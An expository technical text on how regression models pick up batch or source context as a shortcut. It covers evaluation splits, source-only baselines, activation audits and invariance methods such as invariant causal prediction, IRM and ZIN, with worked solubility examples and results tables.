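When a regression model relies on batch context, its errors tend to lean towards the values that each source supplied in training. Suppose a prediction mixes the true value $y$ with the mean $m$ of the source's training values:

$$s=(1-b)\,y+b\,m,\qquad s-y=b\,(m-y).$$

The error is then proportional to the distance between the example's true value and its source's average. Laboratory A's compounds have an average log S of −1. With $b=0.25$, the model predicts −1.75 for a compound from A whose true log S is −2, an error of 0.25, and −4 for one whose true log S is −5, an error of 1. A classifier built on the same mixture would give the wrong class only once the context outweighed the signal.

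### Graded errors

Xu and colleagues demonstrated this contrast in their study of what they call deep spurious regression. They built two tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The target was the digit in the classification task and the rotation angle of a digit 2 in the regression task. Each image had a red, blue or green background, and in training each colour appeared mostly with its own part of the target range. For each colour, both tasks had the same training distribution over the target range, and both test sets covered all combinations of colour and target equally. Outside a colour's usual range, the classifier's errors were nearly all-or-nothing, while the regression model's errors rose smoothly with the distance from that range.

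The comparison is imperfect because the images differ as well as the targets. A 2 rotated by 31 degrees looks almost the same as one rotated by 30, but a 4 doesn't look like a slightly altered 3, so some of the smoothness probably comes from the images.

Another version of the regression task used four colours. Each colour had 450 training images in its own 45-degree range and 150 spread over the other 135 degrees. The average error was 7.5 degrees for combinations of colour and angle with more than 100 training images, 20.2 degrees for those with 20 to 100, 15.3 degrees for those with fewer than 20, and 13.5 degrees for those with none. The number of training images is therefore a poor guide to where such a model will fail.

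### Four real data sets

Xu and colleagues then trained models by ERM on four larger data sets. UTKFace pairs photographs of faces with ages, and the context is ethnic group. SkyFinder is the webcam temperature task, with the camera as context, and PovertyMap is the satellite poverty task, with the country as context. In CodeNet the inputs are computer programs, the target is the run time in milliseconds, and the context is the programming language. The researchers divided each target range into bins and counted the training examples for every combination of bin and context. The table gives ERM's mean absolute error on the test data.

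| Data set | More than 100 training examples | 20 to 100 | Fewer than 20 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyFinder (°C) | 2.27 | 2.94 | 4.49 | 5.22 |
| UTKFace (years) | 4.34 | 6.24 | 7.19 | 9.83 |
| PovertyMap (index points) | 0.256 | 0.335 | 0.494 | 0.744 |
| CodeNet (ms) | 165.4 | 268.8 | 529.8 | – |

The error on combinations the training data doesn't cover is more than double the error on the best-covered ones for SkyFinder and UTKFace, and nearly triple for PovertyMap. The test data come from the same cameras and countries as the training data, so these figures don't measure error on unfamiliar batches.

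Scarce data would cause some of the rise in error even without a shortcut. When the researchers cut the UTKFace training set to a half and then to a fifth, the overall error rose from 7.39 years to 8.13 and then 10.33, even though a smaller set should have much the same link between ethnic group and age. The uncovered combinations also tend to lie at the extremes of the target range, where any model that avoids extreme predictions will predict too close to the middle. In CodeNet, every language contributes 1,500 training programs, and their run times follow a bell curve. If that curve is much the same for all languages, then language is a weak predictor of run time in training, and the rise in error on CodeNet is mostly due to scarce data.

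Signed errors would help to separate the two causes. For compounds with a true log S of −3, the average of the pooled data, a model that only predicts too close to the overall average makes no systematic error, but one that relies on laboratory style predicts too high for compounds from A and too low for those from B. Absolute errors hide this difference. The check isn't conclusive, since an offset between the two laboratories' instruments can also produce signed differences, but it takes little extra work once the predictions exist.

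### Smoothing, reweighting and their modest gains

A common response to uneven coverage is to give rare combinations of target value and source more weight in training. Inverse reweighting divides each example's weight by the number of examples in its combination, so examples from a combination with only one or two can get very large weights. Xu and colleagues smooth the counts before dividing, reasoning that neighbouring target values and similar sources carry related information.

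Within each source $a$, they estimate a smooth density $\hat p_a(y)$ of the target values. Across sources, they replace the count $n_{k,a}$ in target bin $k$ with a weighted sum, and then combine the two into a weight $w$ for each example:

$$\tilde n_{k,a}=\sum_{a'}K_{aa'}\,n_{k,a'},\qquad w=\frac{1}{\hat p_a(y)^{\alpha}\;\tilde n_{k,a}^{\,\alpha}} .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of the reweighting, and $K_{aa'}$ is the share that source $a'$ contributes to the count for source $a$. The two proposed methods differ only in how they obtain $K$. L-MDS treats two cameras as similar if they recorded similar temperatures, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. F-MDS compares the average internal features that the network computes for each camera and updates the comparison during training. Both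 methods use multidimensional scaling to place the sources on a two-dimensional map that preserves these distances as well as possible. $K_{aa'}$ then falls with the distance between $a$ and $a'$ on the map. Both methods need to know the source of every training example.

The next table compares overall mean absolute errors. GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest current loss. RnC arranges the internal representation so that distances between examples follow the order of their targets. DANN trains the representation so that a second network cannot predict the source from it.

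| Method | UTKFace | SkyFinder | PovertyMap | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.39 | 3.68 | 0.504 | 268.7 |
| Inverse reweighting | 8.42 | 4.25 | 0.522 | 253.7 |
| Square-root reweighting | 7.31 | 3.53 | 0.512 | 248.2 |
| GroupDRO | 7.43 | 3.62 | 0.492 | – |
| RnC | 7.38 | 3.49 | 0.494 | – |
| DANN | 7.97 | 4.04 | 0.689 | 276.0 |
| L-MDS | 7.30 | 3.54 | 0.486 | 243.4 |
| F-MDS | 7.22 | 3.56 | 0.488 | 250.5 |

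The better of the two smoothing methods improves on ERM by 2% to 4% on the image data and by 9% on CodeNet. In a ranking averaged over many error measures and all the data sets, L-MDS came first (3.55), F-MDS second (3.68), RnC third (4.70) and DANN last (9.69). This ranking omits square-root reweighting, a simple method that divides by the square root of the count. Its ranks on the four data sets average 4.63, which would have put it third.

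The gains also depend on tuning. The UTKFace result for F-MDS, 7.22 years, is the best of twelve settings in Xu and colleagues' comparison, and six of the other settings did slightly worse than ERM. The improvement is clearer where data are missing entirely. After the researchers removed some age intervals and the youngest and oldest ages from the UTKFace training data, F-MDS lowered the error inside the gaps from 13.5 to 12.0 years and outside the remaining age range from 25.7 to 20.9, with almost no change elsewhere. Even so, on the full image data sets, the F-MDS error on uncovered combinations is at least twice its error on the best-covered ones.

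On PovertyMap, DANN's error on the best-covered combinations was 0.796, compared with 0.256 for ERM, so the method performed worse even where data were plentiful. A plausible reason is that the features that identify a country also carry information about its poverty. The researchers tried only one strength of the adversarial term, and a weaker one might have increased the error less.

### Random and held-out-batch splits

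Most published test errors come from a random split, which assigns individual examples to the training or test set by chance. Every source then appears in both sets, with the same link between context and target. The laboratory-recognising rule keeps its mean squared error of 1 however often such a split is repeated. A held-out-batch split keeps whole acquisition batches out of training, so it tests the model on sources whose usual values the model could not have learned.

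*Beyond Group Splits* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter when a model predicts how many days of shelf life an avocado has left. The mean absolute error was 1.76 days when images were assigned to training or test at random, 2.30 days when all images of one fruit stayed on the same side, and 3.60 days when a whole storage regime was kept out of training. The first increase reflects the benefit of having seen the same fruit before, since it persisted when the researchers compared the first two models on the same test images (1.77 against 2.32 days). The second increase combines several effects. For example, fruit in an unfamiliar regime may ripen at an unfamiliar rate, which would make prediction harder even for a model that uses no shortcut.

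The choice of data to hold out depends on the intended use. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied research, advises holding out centres or devices according to the claim one wants to make about deployment. For models of storm damage, *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models* (2026) distinguishes prediction in a new place, tested by holding out a state, from prediction of a new event, tested by holding out a date across the whole region. It treats the random split as the best case, with an $R^2$ of about 45% for the percentage of customers without power and 33% for their number. In chemistry, the unit to hold out is often the publication. *From fragmented data to actionable design* (2026), on the chemical recycling of plastics, keeps all experiments from one literature source in the same fold.

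Preprocessing can also leak information about the held-out batch into the model. This happens when a modeller estimates a normalisation or batch correction from all the rows before splitting the data. *Model validation in machine learning* therefore recommends estimating every such step on the training data alone and applying it unchanged to the rest.

$R^2$ can be misleading here. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target in the test data. A solubility model with a mean squared error of 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.8 on the pooled data, where the variance is 5, and an $R^2$ of 0 inside laboratory A, where the variance is 1, although it is equally accurate in both. A constant offset can also lower $R^2$. If a model predicts exactly two log units too high for every compound from a new laboratory where the variance is 1, its $R^2$ there is −3, even though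 it ranks the compounds perfectly.

This problem arises in *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI* (2026), which uses regression to relate people's IQ to how much they move in a brain scanner. The model trains on 18 sites and predicts the nineteenth. Because sites may differ in baseline motion, the study treats a negative $R^2$ as evidence against a single pooled predictor that works at every site, not as proof that IQ and motion are unrelated within each site. Reporting each held-out site's mean error separately from the spread of its errors would make this distinction visible.

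A poor result on held-out batches shows that the model doesn't transfer, but not why. A good result doesn't rule out shortcuts, because the split exposes only those whose link with the target differs in the held-out batch. For example, if every hospital in the data scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, a model that recognises portable machines will pass any test that holds out one of those hospitals.

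Splitting the data by batch also doesn't reveal whether the training data are confounded. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for finding data leakage, tests whether a model's score exceeds what it gets after the outcomes are randomly shuffled. In simulations with no real signal, where batch and outcome were confounded, this test almost always flagged a problem under other kinds of split, but did so in only 2% of runs when the folds followed the batches, because all the samples in a test fold then shared one batch. To find out how strong the confounding is, a modeller has to compare results from the two kinds of split or look at the batch labels directly.

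Swapping prediction models between two sites is one way to check whether the sites differ only in the kinds of patients they see or also in how the features relate to the outcome. *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings* (2026) fits a separate ridge regression for each site on a shared representation of the patients, then predicts outcomes for each site's patients with the other site's model. Over 1,000 runs, this swap raised the mean squared error by 99.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 40.4 percentage points. The paper describes the check as exploratory. The large increase is consistent with a relation that varies between sites, which is the definition of batch context. However, a model can also predict poorly because the other site's patients lie outside the range it was fitted on, so the comparison works best where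 the two groups overlap.

### Source-only baselines

A source-only baseline is a model that receives only information about where an example came from. For a regression with recorded batches, the simplest version predicts each batch's training mean. In the solubility example, this baseline has an $R^2$ of 0.80 on a random split. A model based on molecular structure with a mean squared error of 0.9 would have an $R^2$ of 0.82, only 0.02 above the baseline, and would explain only 10% of the variance within each laboratory.

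*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found that a classifier given only the subject field, and none of the text, correctly labeled every article in a widely used collection of true and fake news. No score on a random split of such data can show that a model has learned anything about truthfulness.

Blevins and Quigley built a chemical version of this baseline from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity. They first trained a model to identify, from a list of 1,815 prolific authors, any author of the paper that reported a molecule. The input was a fingerprint of 2,048 yes-or-no entries showing which small fragments the molecule contains. They never split molecules with the same core structure between the training and test sets. The model's top prediction was correct for 27% of the test molecules, and its top five predictions included a correct author for 60%. Five guesses based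 only on how often each author appears would include a correct author for 0.15%.

They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Its only inputs were the protein's identity and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model. The table compares it with models of the same type that received other inputs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random active example above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance. Average precision is higher when more of a model's top-ranked candidates are active, and a random model scores about 0.25.

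| Input besides the protein | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Structure fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

The AUROCs of the author model and the structure model differ by 0.004, far less than the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of about 0.065 for both models. Blevins and Quigley conclude that much of a simple structure-based model's performance on this benchmark can be achieved using information about who tends to work on what.

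A serious objection is that the second model may have used ordinary relations between structure and activity, because the author probabilities are themselves computed from structure. The 1,815 probabilities can retain much of the chemical information. When Blevins and Quigley trained simple linear models to recover individual fingerprint entries from them, the median AUROC was about 0.9, which supports the objection. They interpret this result as showing how tightly chemistry and authorship are entangled in public data, which may also be true. A stricter baseline would use each molecule's recorded author instead of probabilities derived from its structure.

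It is also unclear how far the study's result applies to regression, because its activity task is binary. A compound counts as active if its measured activity is at least 6 on a logarithmic scale, meaning a concentration of one micromolar or less. Authorship may help a model more in classifying compounds this way than in predicting their activity values. Blevins and Quigley recommend keeping all of an author's molecules on the same side of the train-test split, but they didn't test such splits, so we don't know how much worse these models would perform on a new chemist's work.

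Even a strict baseline can only show that a shortcut is available. If source alone predicts as well as the full model, the full model may still be using the intrinsic signal. If the baseline is weak, the model may still be relying on the shortcut. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) describes a constructed question-answering benchmark on which metadata alone was only moderately predictive (it scored 0.643, compared with 1 on another constructed benchmark), yet changing the evidence that the model was supposed to read had no measurable effect on its performance. Learning what a model depends on requires changing its input. The result can also vary with the model tested, since on two real benchmarks, tests with a stronger reader showed a dependence on evidence that tests with a weak one had missed or understated.

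### Targets nested within sources

Baselines and held-out batches are hardest to interpret when each source covers only its own part of the target. Schuler and Schuler (2026) examined such a case in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, using 5,814 three-dimensional scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. They trained one neural network to distinguish mutant mice from controls and another to identify the mutated gene, with random splits for both.

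The first network classified 87.2% of the test mice correctly, but this alone doesn't show that mutations leave a recognisable mark on the skull, because a classifier given only the study each mouse came from was right for 87.4%. Most control mice came from four surveys of natural variation that contained no mutants, so recognising those surveys was enough to classify their mice.

The network's errors also suggest that it relied on context. It mistook only 4% of the controls from the surveys for mutants, but 68% of the controls from studies that also contained mutants. In the nine studies with both kinds of mouse in the test data, its AUROC was 0.73. It was 0.99 on the remaining mice, whose study alone determined whether they were mutants or controls. The overall AUROC of 0.93 combines the two groups.

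The second network identified the right gene, out of 16, for 84.8% of the test mutants. A model given only recorded facts such as study, strain and sex reached 72.0%. In 18 of its 20 mistakes, the second network chose another gene from the same study and mouse strain, compared with about two expected by chance. Most of the mistakes looked biologically sensible because they confused genes with related functions, but laboratories tend to study related genes together, so shared study context could produce the same pattern. A solubility model that confuses members of one compound series could mislead a chemist in the same way.

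Schuler and Schuler also retrained the first network on 924 mice, with equal numbers of mutants and controls for every combination of study, strain, life phase and sex, so that these four variables could not predict which mice were mutants. The network still reached an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups, so some difference between mutants and controls remained, though it could have come from the scanning session, which nobody had recorded. When they held out whole studies, the average fell to between 0.63 and 0.65. That drop doesn't prove the remaining signal was a shortcut, because different mutations change the skull in different ways. In one held-out study the mutants had larger skulls than the controls, whereas in most others their skulls were smaller or about the same size.

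The data set is extreme and the tasks are classification, but three of the study's six checks apply directly to regression. The modeller can tabulate how the target varies between sources, compare the model with a source-only baseline, and measure the error within each source. Only the within-source check measures what the model adds once the source is fixed, but a second, unrecorded batch structure can also produce a low within-source error.

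Nesting also limits held-out-batch splits. Each of the 16 genes came from a single study, so holding out that study leaves no training examples of the gene. In regression the test is still possible, because a model can output values absent from its training data. But if only one laboratory measured compounds with values below −4, holding out its data tests both extrapolation and reliance on context.

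### What a model contains and what it uses

Some audits examine the model's activations, usually with a linear probe for the source or some other property. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the prediction depends on it. The probe can succeed merely because the property correlates with the target in the audit data.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each property accounts for, given all the other properties and the target. Their method finds the weighted combination of activations and the weighted combination of properties that have the largest covariance, removes them from the data, and repeats the search on what is left. It then divides the explained variance of each combination among the properties in order of their weights, so the property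 with the largest weight receives everything it shares with the others. The method reports variation that no property explains as a separate remainder.

In simulated images with 100 candidate properties, 15 of which influenced the models, ICON's estimated shares in the internal layers were closer to the truth than those of seven alternatives. In the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output, partial $R^2$ from an ordinary multiple regression had a slightly lower error (0.14, compared with ICON's 0.15), so this simpler calculation may be enough for a regression model that outputs one number.

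A test on skin-cancer images shows how probes mislead. Rane and colleagues audited a model trained on images without a certain microscope artefact, using test images where the artefact correlated with melanoma. As they raised that correlation from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the artefact rose to as much as 12% of the total, while ICON's score stayed below 1%.

In one regression example, a network predicts people's age from brain scans with a mean absolute error of 2.89 years. A probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age. A second method, ICON, attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other properties together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The researchers then checked the eight properties that either method had ranked highly in two more ways. They could construct shifted test sets for six of these properties,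 and the error changed by no more than 0.07 years on average, which was not significant. A more sensitive statistical test found that the predictions depended slightly on three properties beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked first.

ICON's rule for shared variance matters a great deal when a batch is strongly correlated with the target. Suppose a solubility model's output gives a weight of 0.51 to the true log S and 0.49 to the laboratory, both in standard units, and the two have a correlation of 0.89. The rule assigns about 95% of the variance to log S because its weight is slightly larger, which leaves 5% for the laboratory. Yet if the laboratories swapped projects, the laboratory term, with nearly half the weight, would push the output in the wrong direction. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that shared variance can't be uniquely assigned and that their rule is a convention,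 chosen to avoid false alarms. With strongly confounded batches, that choice leads to missed shortcuts. The method also assumes that activations encode properties linearly, and it can't find a property that nobody annotated.

The researchers recommend following up any suspected shortcut with a targeted test. In a model that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans, an audit with ICON identified sex as the main influence on the output. When the researchers retrained the model on a subsample in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (chance is 50%). The smaller training set may explain some of the drop, but the result is consistent with the audit. This test was possible only because the data included men and women in both groups.

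## What it takes to tell intrinsic signal from context

Telling intrinsic signal from context requires information about how the data change between environments, or an assumption that replaces that information. Most methods start from invariance, the idea that a predictor's best fit stays the same across environments if it uses intrinsic features but changes if it uses context.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with a small regression problem. In the notation used so far, environment $e$ produces

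$$c\sim N(0,\sigma_e^2),\qquad y=c+N(0,\sigma_e^2),\qquad q=y+N(0,1).$$

The context $q$ is a consequence of the target here, like a dilution that a technician chooses after seeing how much of a compound dissolves. The environments differ only in $\sigma_e^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Least squares then gives these weights:

| Features used | $\sigma_e^2=10$ | $\sigma_e^2=20$ |
|---|---|---|
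| $c$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $q$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $c$ and $q$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $c$ alone has the same weight in both environments. It is also the least accurate on the training data, with a mean squared error of 15, compared with 0.94 for a pooled regression on both features. As in the earlier two-feature example, the wrong model has the lower training error, and only comparing the environments reveals the problem.

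### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They assume that some set $S^*$ of the measured features satisfies

$$y^e=\mu+\gamma^\top x^e_{S^*}+\varepsilon^e,\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F,\qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } x^e_{S^*},$$

with the same intercept $\mu$, weights $\gamma$ and noise distribution $F$ in every environment. The distribution of the features themselves may change in any way. The direct causes of the target form such a set, provided that nothing which differs between environments acts on the target directly.

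The method tests every possible set $S$ of features. One version fits a regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance allows. A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments. The method then keeps only the features that appear in every set that passed:

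$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S\ \text{not rejected}} S,\qquad P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

The guarantee follows because a test at level $\alpha$ rejects the true set $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever $S^*$ passes, the intersection contains only features in $S^*$. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable features. With a single environment, the empty set always satisfies the assumption, so the method identifies no causal features.

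This caution limits the method's use. Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and a molecular fingerprint with 2,048 entries has far too many to test. Individual image pixels are also poor candidates for causes. In the example above, the method would reject even the correct set, because the variance of the noise in $y$ differs between the two environments.

### Invariant risk minimisation

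Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a training objective. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a final predictor $w$ that acts on it:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Minimizing the sum favors accurate predictions, as in ordinary training. The constraint requires that replacing $w$ with another final predictor would not lower the error in any environment. For squared error, this means that the average target for a given value of $\Phi$ is the same in all environments where that value occurs.

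The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it hard to train with. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes $w$ at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

$$\min_s\ \sum_e\Bigl[R^e(s)+\lambda\Bigl(\tfrac{d}{dw}R^e(w\,s)\Big|_{w=1}\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

With squared error, the derivative is $2\,\mathbb E^e[s(s-y)]$, which is zero when multiplying all predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error in that environment. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and this property.

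The two-environment example shows how the penalty can exclude context. For a prediction $s=ac+bq$,

$$\mathbb E^e[s(s-y)]=\sigma_e^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2 .$$

With one environment, infinitely many pairs of weights make this zero. With two different values of $\sigma_e^2$, the bracket and $b^2$ must both be zero, which leaves only $b=0$ with $a=1$ or $a=0$. Of these, $a=1$, the invariant predictor, has the lower error. Summed over both environments, the errors are 30 for the invariant predictor and 1.9 for pooled least squares, whose penalty is 0.69 before multiplication by $\lambda$. The objective is therefore lower for pooled least squares than for the invariant predictor until $\lambda$ exceeds about 41.

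IRM also uses mini-batches. It multiplies the derivatives from two random mini-batches of the same environment to get an unbiased estimate of the squared derivative, but it does not treat the mini-batches themselves as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues state that two random subsets of one data set do not count as diverse environments, so the shuffled mini-batches of Li and colleagues would not count either.

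### Why pooled data are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that invariant features cannot be learned from pooled inputs and targets alone without further assumptions. This matters because many data sets do not record who measured what. The paper's example has a binary label and two binary features, which can be thought of as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit.

The two environments contribute equal amounts of data. In one process, shape is the invariant feature. The label agrees with shape 75% of the time in both environments, and colour then agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the opposite process, colour is the invariant feature and shape is the context.

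| Agreement with the label | Shape invariant: environments 1 and 2 | Colour invariant: environments 1 and 2 | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% | 75% |
| Colour | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% | 85% |

In both processes, shape and colour are independent of each other once the label is known, so the pooled data, which have the same averages, also have the same joint distribution. Both features agree with the label in $0.75\times0.85=63.75\%$ of examples, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only these data must treat the two cases alike, so it will be wrong about at least one. With environment labels, the table shows which feature is stable.

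The theorem generalises the example. Suppose pooled data with distribution $P(X,Y)$ have invariant features $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$. Then there is another process with invariant features $X_v'$ and spurious features $X_s'$ such that

$$X_v'\neq X_v,\qquad X_v'\cap X_s\neq\varnothing,$$

and this process, with suitable noise, produces exactly the same $P(X,Y)$. In other words, some of the features that were spurious have become invariant.

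The proof covers regression, because it allows the target to be any real number. In the simplest case it swaps the roles of the two features. It draws a random number $\eta$ evenly between 0 and 1 and sets

$$Y'=F^{-1}_{Y\mid X_s}(\eta),$$

which is the value at quantile $\eta$ of the target's distribution given the spurious feature. This gives $Y'$ the correct relation to $X_s$. The proof then generates the old invariant feature from its distribution given $Y'$ and $X_s$, which completes the original joint distribution. Peters and colleagues give a linear counterpart: for jointly Gaussian data from one environment, every subset of the features has regression weights that satisfy their invariance assumption.

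Lin and colleagues also tested the argument on images. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape determines the label, apart from random label errors, and colour is the context. They built a reversed version, MCOLOR, in which colour determines the label and shape is the context. In both test sets, the context agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
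|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the invariant feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference, which guesses the environments from the data, does slightly better than IRM on Colored MNIST but fails on MCOLOR. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training sets, so ERM relies on colour in both. Environment inference treats whatever ERM relies on as the context, but colour is the context only in Colored MNIST. These results are for classification, with no equivalent pair of regression data sets, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a different outcome for a numerical target.

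### Environment inference and its hidden assumption

The method in this test comes from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021). It first trains a reference model, usually by ERM. It then assigns each training example to one of two environments to maximize the reference model's IRM penalty, and finally trains a new model on those environments with an invariance method.

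Inferring environments from the data can be useful because records of origin are often missing or confidential, and the recorded groups may not be the ones that expose a shortcut. On Colored MNIST, Creager and colleagues obtained a test accuracy of 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the environments supplied with the data. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, their method raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.3% to 78.7%.

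They also ran a regression experiment based on Arjovsky and colleagues' example, with several causal and non-causal features. They measured how far the learned weights were from the correct ones, which are 1 for causal features and 0 for non-causal features. The mean squared errors were 0.83 and 0.82 for ERM, 0.67 and 0.64 for IRM with the original environments, and 0.15 and 0.15 for IRM with inferred environments. The improvement with inferred environments is large, although those errors varied between the five runs by more than their average.

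ERM relied on the non-causal features in that experiment, as the method requires. The squared-error formula shows why this reliance is needed. The penalty for an inferred environment depends on the sum of $s_i(s_i-y_i)$ over its examples, so the total penalty is largest when examples with positive values are in one environment and those with negative values are in the other. This separates predictions that are too far from zero from those that are too close to it. If the reference model relies on context, the split groups examples by how the context misleads it. If the model already relies on the intrinsic signal, its errors are mostly noise. Sorting by noise makes the target systematically higher than the signal implies in one environment and lower in the other, so the intrinsic signal appears unstable.

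Creager and colleagues observed this failure on Colored MNIST. When they reduced the share of randomly wrong labels from 25% to below 10%, shape became the better predictor, ERM learned it, and environment inference failed. A reference model that they programmed to use only colour worked at every noise level. For Waterbirds, they trained the reference model for only one pass through the data, because longer training gave worse results. Such choices assume that a model learns context first. The results on simplicity bias suggest that this is often true, but a modeller with pooled data cannot check it.

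### Where the missing information can come from

Interventions are the most direct source of evidence for telling intrinsic signal from context. If laboratories A and B each made some compounds for the other's project, house style and solubility would vary separately. The modeller would not need to know exactly which features the exchange had changed. Peters and colleagues require only that the change leave the relation between the target and its causes intact. They also accept uncontrolled changes, such as observations from a new setting.

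A variable recorded alongside the data, such as the time or place of measurement, can also supply the information. Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, that learns to divide the examples into environments using only an auxiliary variable $Z$. They prove that it works, under some technical assumptions, when $Z$ meets two conditions, and that it fails when either is violated. Write $L(Y\mid X)$ for the lowest possible squared error when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $\rho(Z)$ for a division into environments. The conditions are

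$$L(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=L(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$L(Y\mid X_s^k)-L(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for each spurious feature }X_s^k\text{ and some }\rho .$$

$Z$ must not help predict the target once the intrinsic features are known, but for each context feature, some division of the data based on $Z$ must change how that feature relates to the target. A cause or consequence of the target is therefore unsuitable as $Z$. In a test classifying land cover from satellite data, accuracy in an unseen region was 66.1% when the data were divided by location and 62.5% when they were divided by climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the information climate itself provides about land cover.

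Peters and colleagues give a similar rule for splitting observational data by hand. The splitting variable must not be the target or anything the target influences. The year a laboratory started a project may qualify, but whether a compound is soluble does not, because splitting on solubility changes the relation between every feature and the target.

Both conditions can fail even for acquisition batch labels, the obvious choice for $Z$. In the solubility example, if a molecule's structure always reveals its laboratory, the rule that predicts −1 for A's compounds and −5 for B's is correct on average in each laboratory. Its IRM penalty is therefore zero when the laboratories serve as environments. The second condition fails because the laboratory label adds nothing to a feature that already identifies the laboratory. The same problem affects any flexible model trained by ERM to the lowest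 possible error. If the input reveals the environment, the model's predictions are already the best ones within each environment, so IRM would not change them.

Invariant causal prediction would be more conservative here. It would accept both the correct chemical features and the house style as possible explanations, then return their intersection, which is empty. To expose the shortcut, the environments have to split the data within laboratories. Dividing the data by year would work if laboratory A studied soluble compounds in some years and less soluble ones in others, because the same house style would then occur with different values of log S.

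The first condition fails when the descriptors are incomplete. Suppose a descriptor $z$ equals the true log S plus noise of variance 0.5. The best prediction from it is $0.667z-0.333$ in laboratory A and $0.667z-1.667$ in laboratory B, because each laboratory's average helps correct for the noise. A molecule with $z=-3$ therefore gets a prediction of −2.33 in A and −3.67 in B. An invariance test would reject the descriptor even though it contains only chemical information. Invariance methods therefore need intrinsic features that capture nearly everything about the target that differs between batches.

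Explicit assumptions can replace extra data. Peters and colleagues list several that other methods use to find causal directions in a single environment, including nonlinear relations, non-Gaussian noise and equal noise variances. Janzing's estimate of confounding from pooled data also relies on an assumption, that many hidden sources act in random directions. These methods are consistent with the theorem of Lin and colleagues because each assumption rules out some of the alternative processes that the theorem allows, but their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

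### How many environments, and how different

Environments that barely differ add little, and neither does a large number of them if they all differ in the same way. For linear regression, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds a predictor that is invariant everywhere if the number of environments exceeds

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r},$$

where $d$ is the number of observed features and $r$ is the rank of the representation, the number of independent directions it keeps. The environments must also be in "linear general position", which means roughly that each one rules out solutions that the others leave open. With 100 features and a representation of rank 50, the bound is 52 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

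Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for classification. In their model, the label shifts the mean of some invariant features by a fixed amount and the mean of $d_e$ context features by an amount that depends on the environment. When the observed data are a linear mixture of these features, the best solution of the IRM objective is the invariant predictor if the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$, but it uses context if $E\le d_e$. A predictor that uses context alone can then satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

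A similar count applies to linear regression. Let $\kappa_e$ list the covariances of the context features with the target in environment $e$, and suppose that the features' own covariance matrix never changes. A combination $p^\top q$ of the context features has the same regression slope everywhere if

$$p^\top\kappa_e=\text{constant}\quad\text{for every } e .$$

Each environment supplies one equation, and each context feature adds one unknown. With five laboratories and twenty context features, many combinations of them will usually appear perfectly stable in all five, with no guarantee that they will be stable in a sixth. Chemists' house styles, scanner settings and image backgrounds can easily have more than five dimensions.

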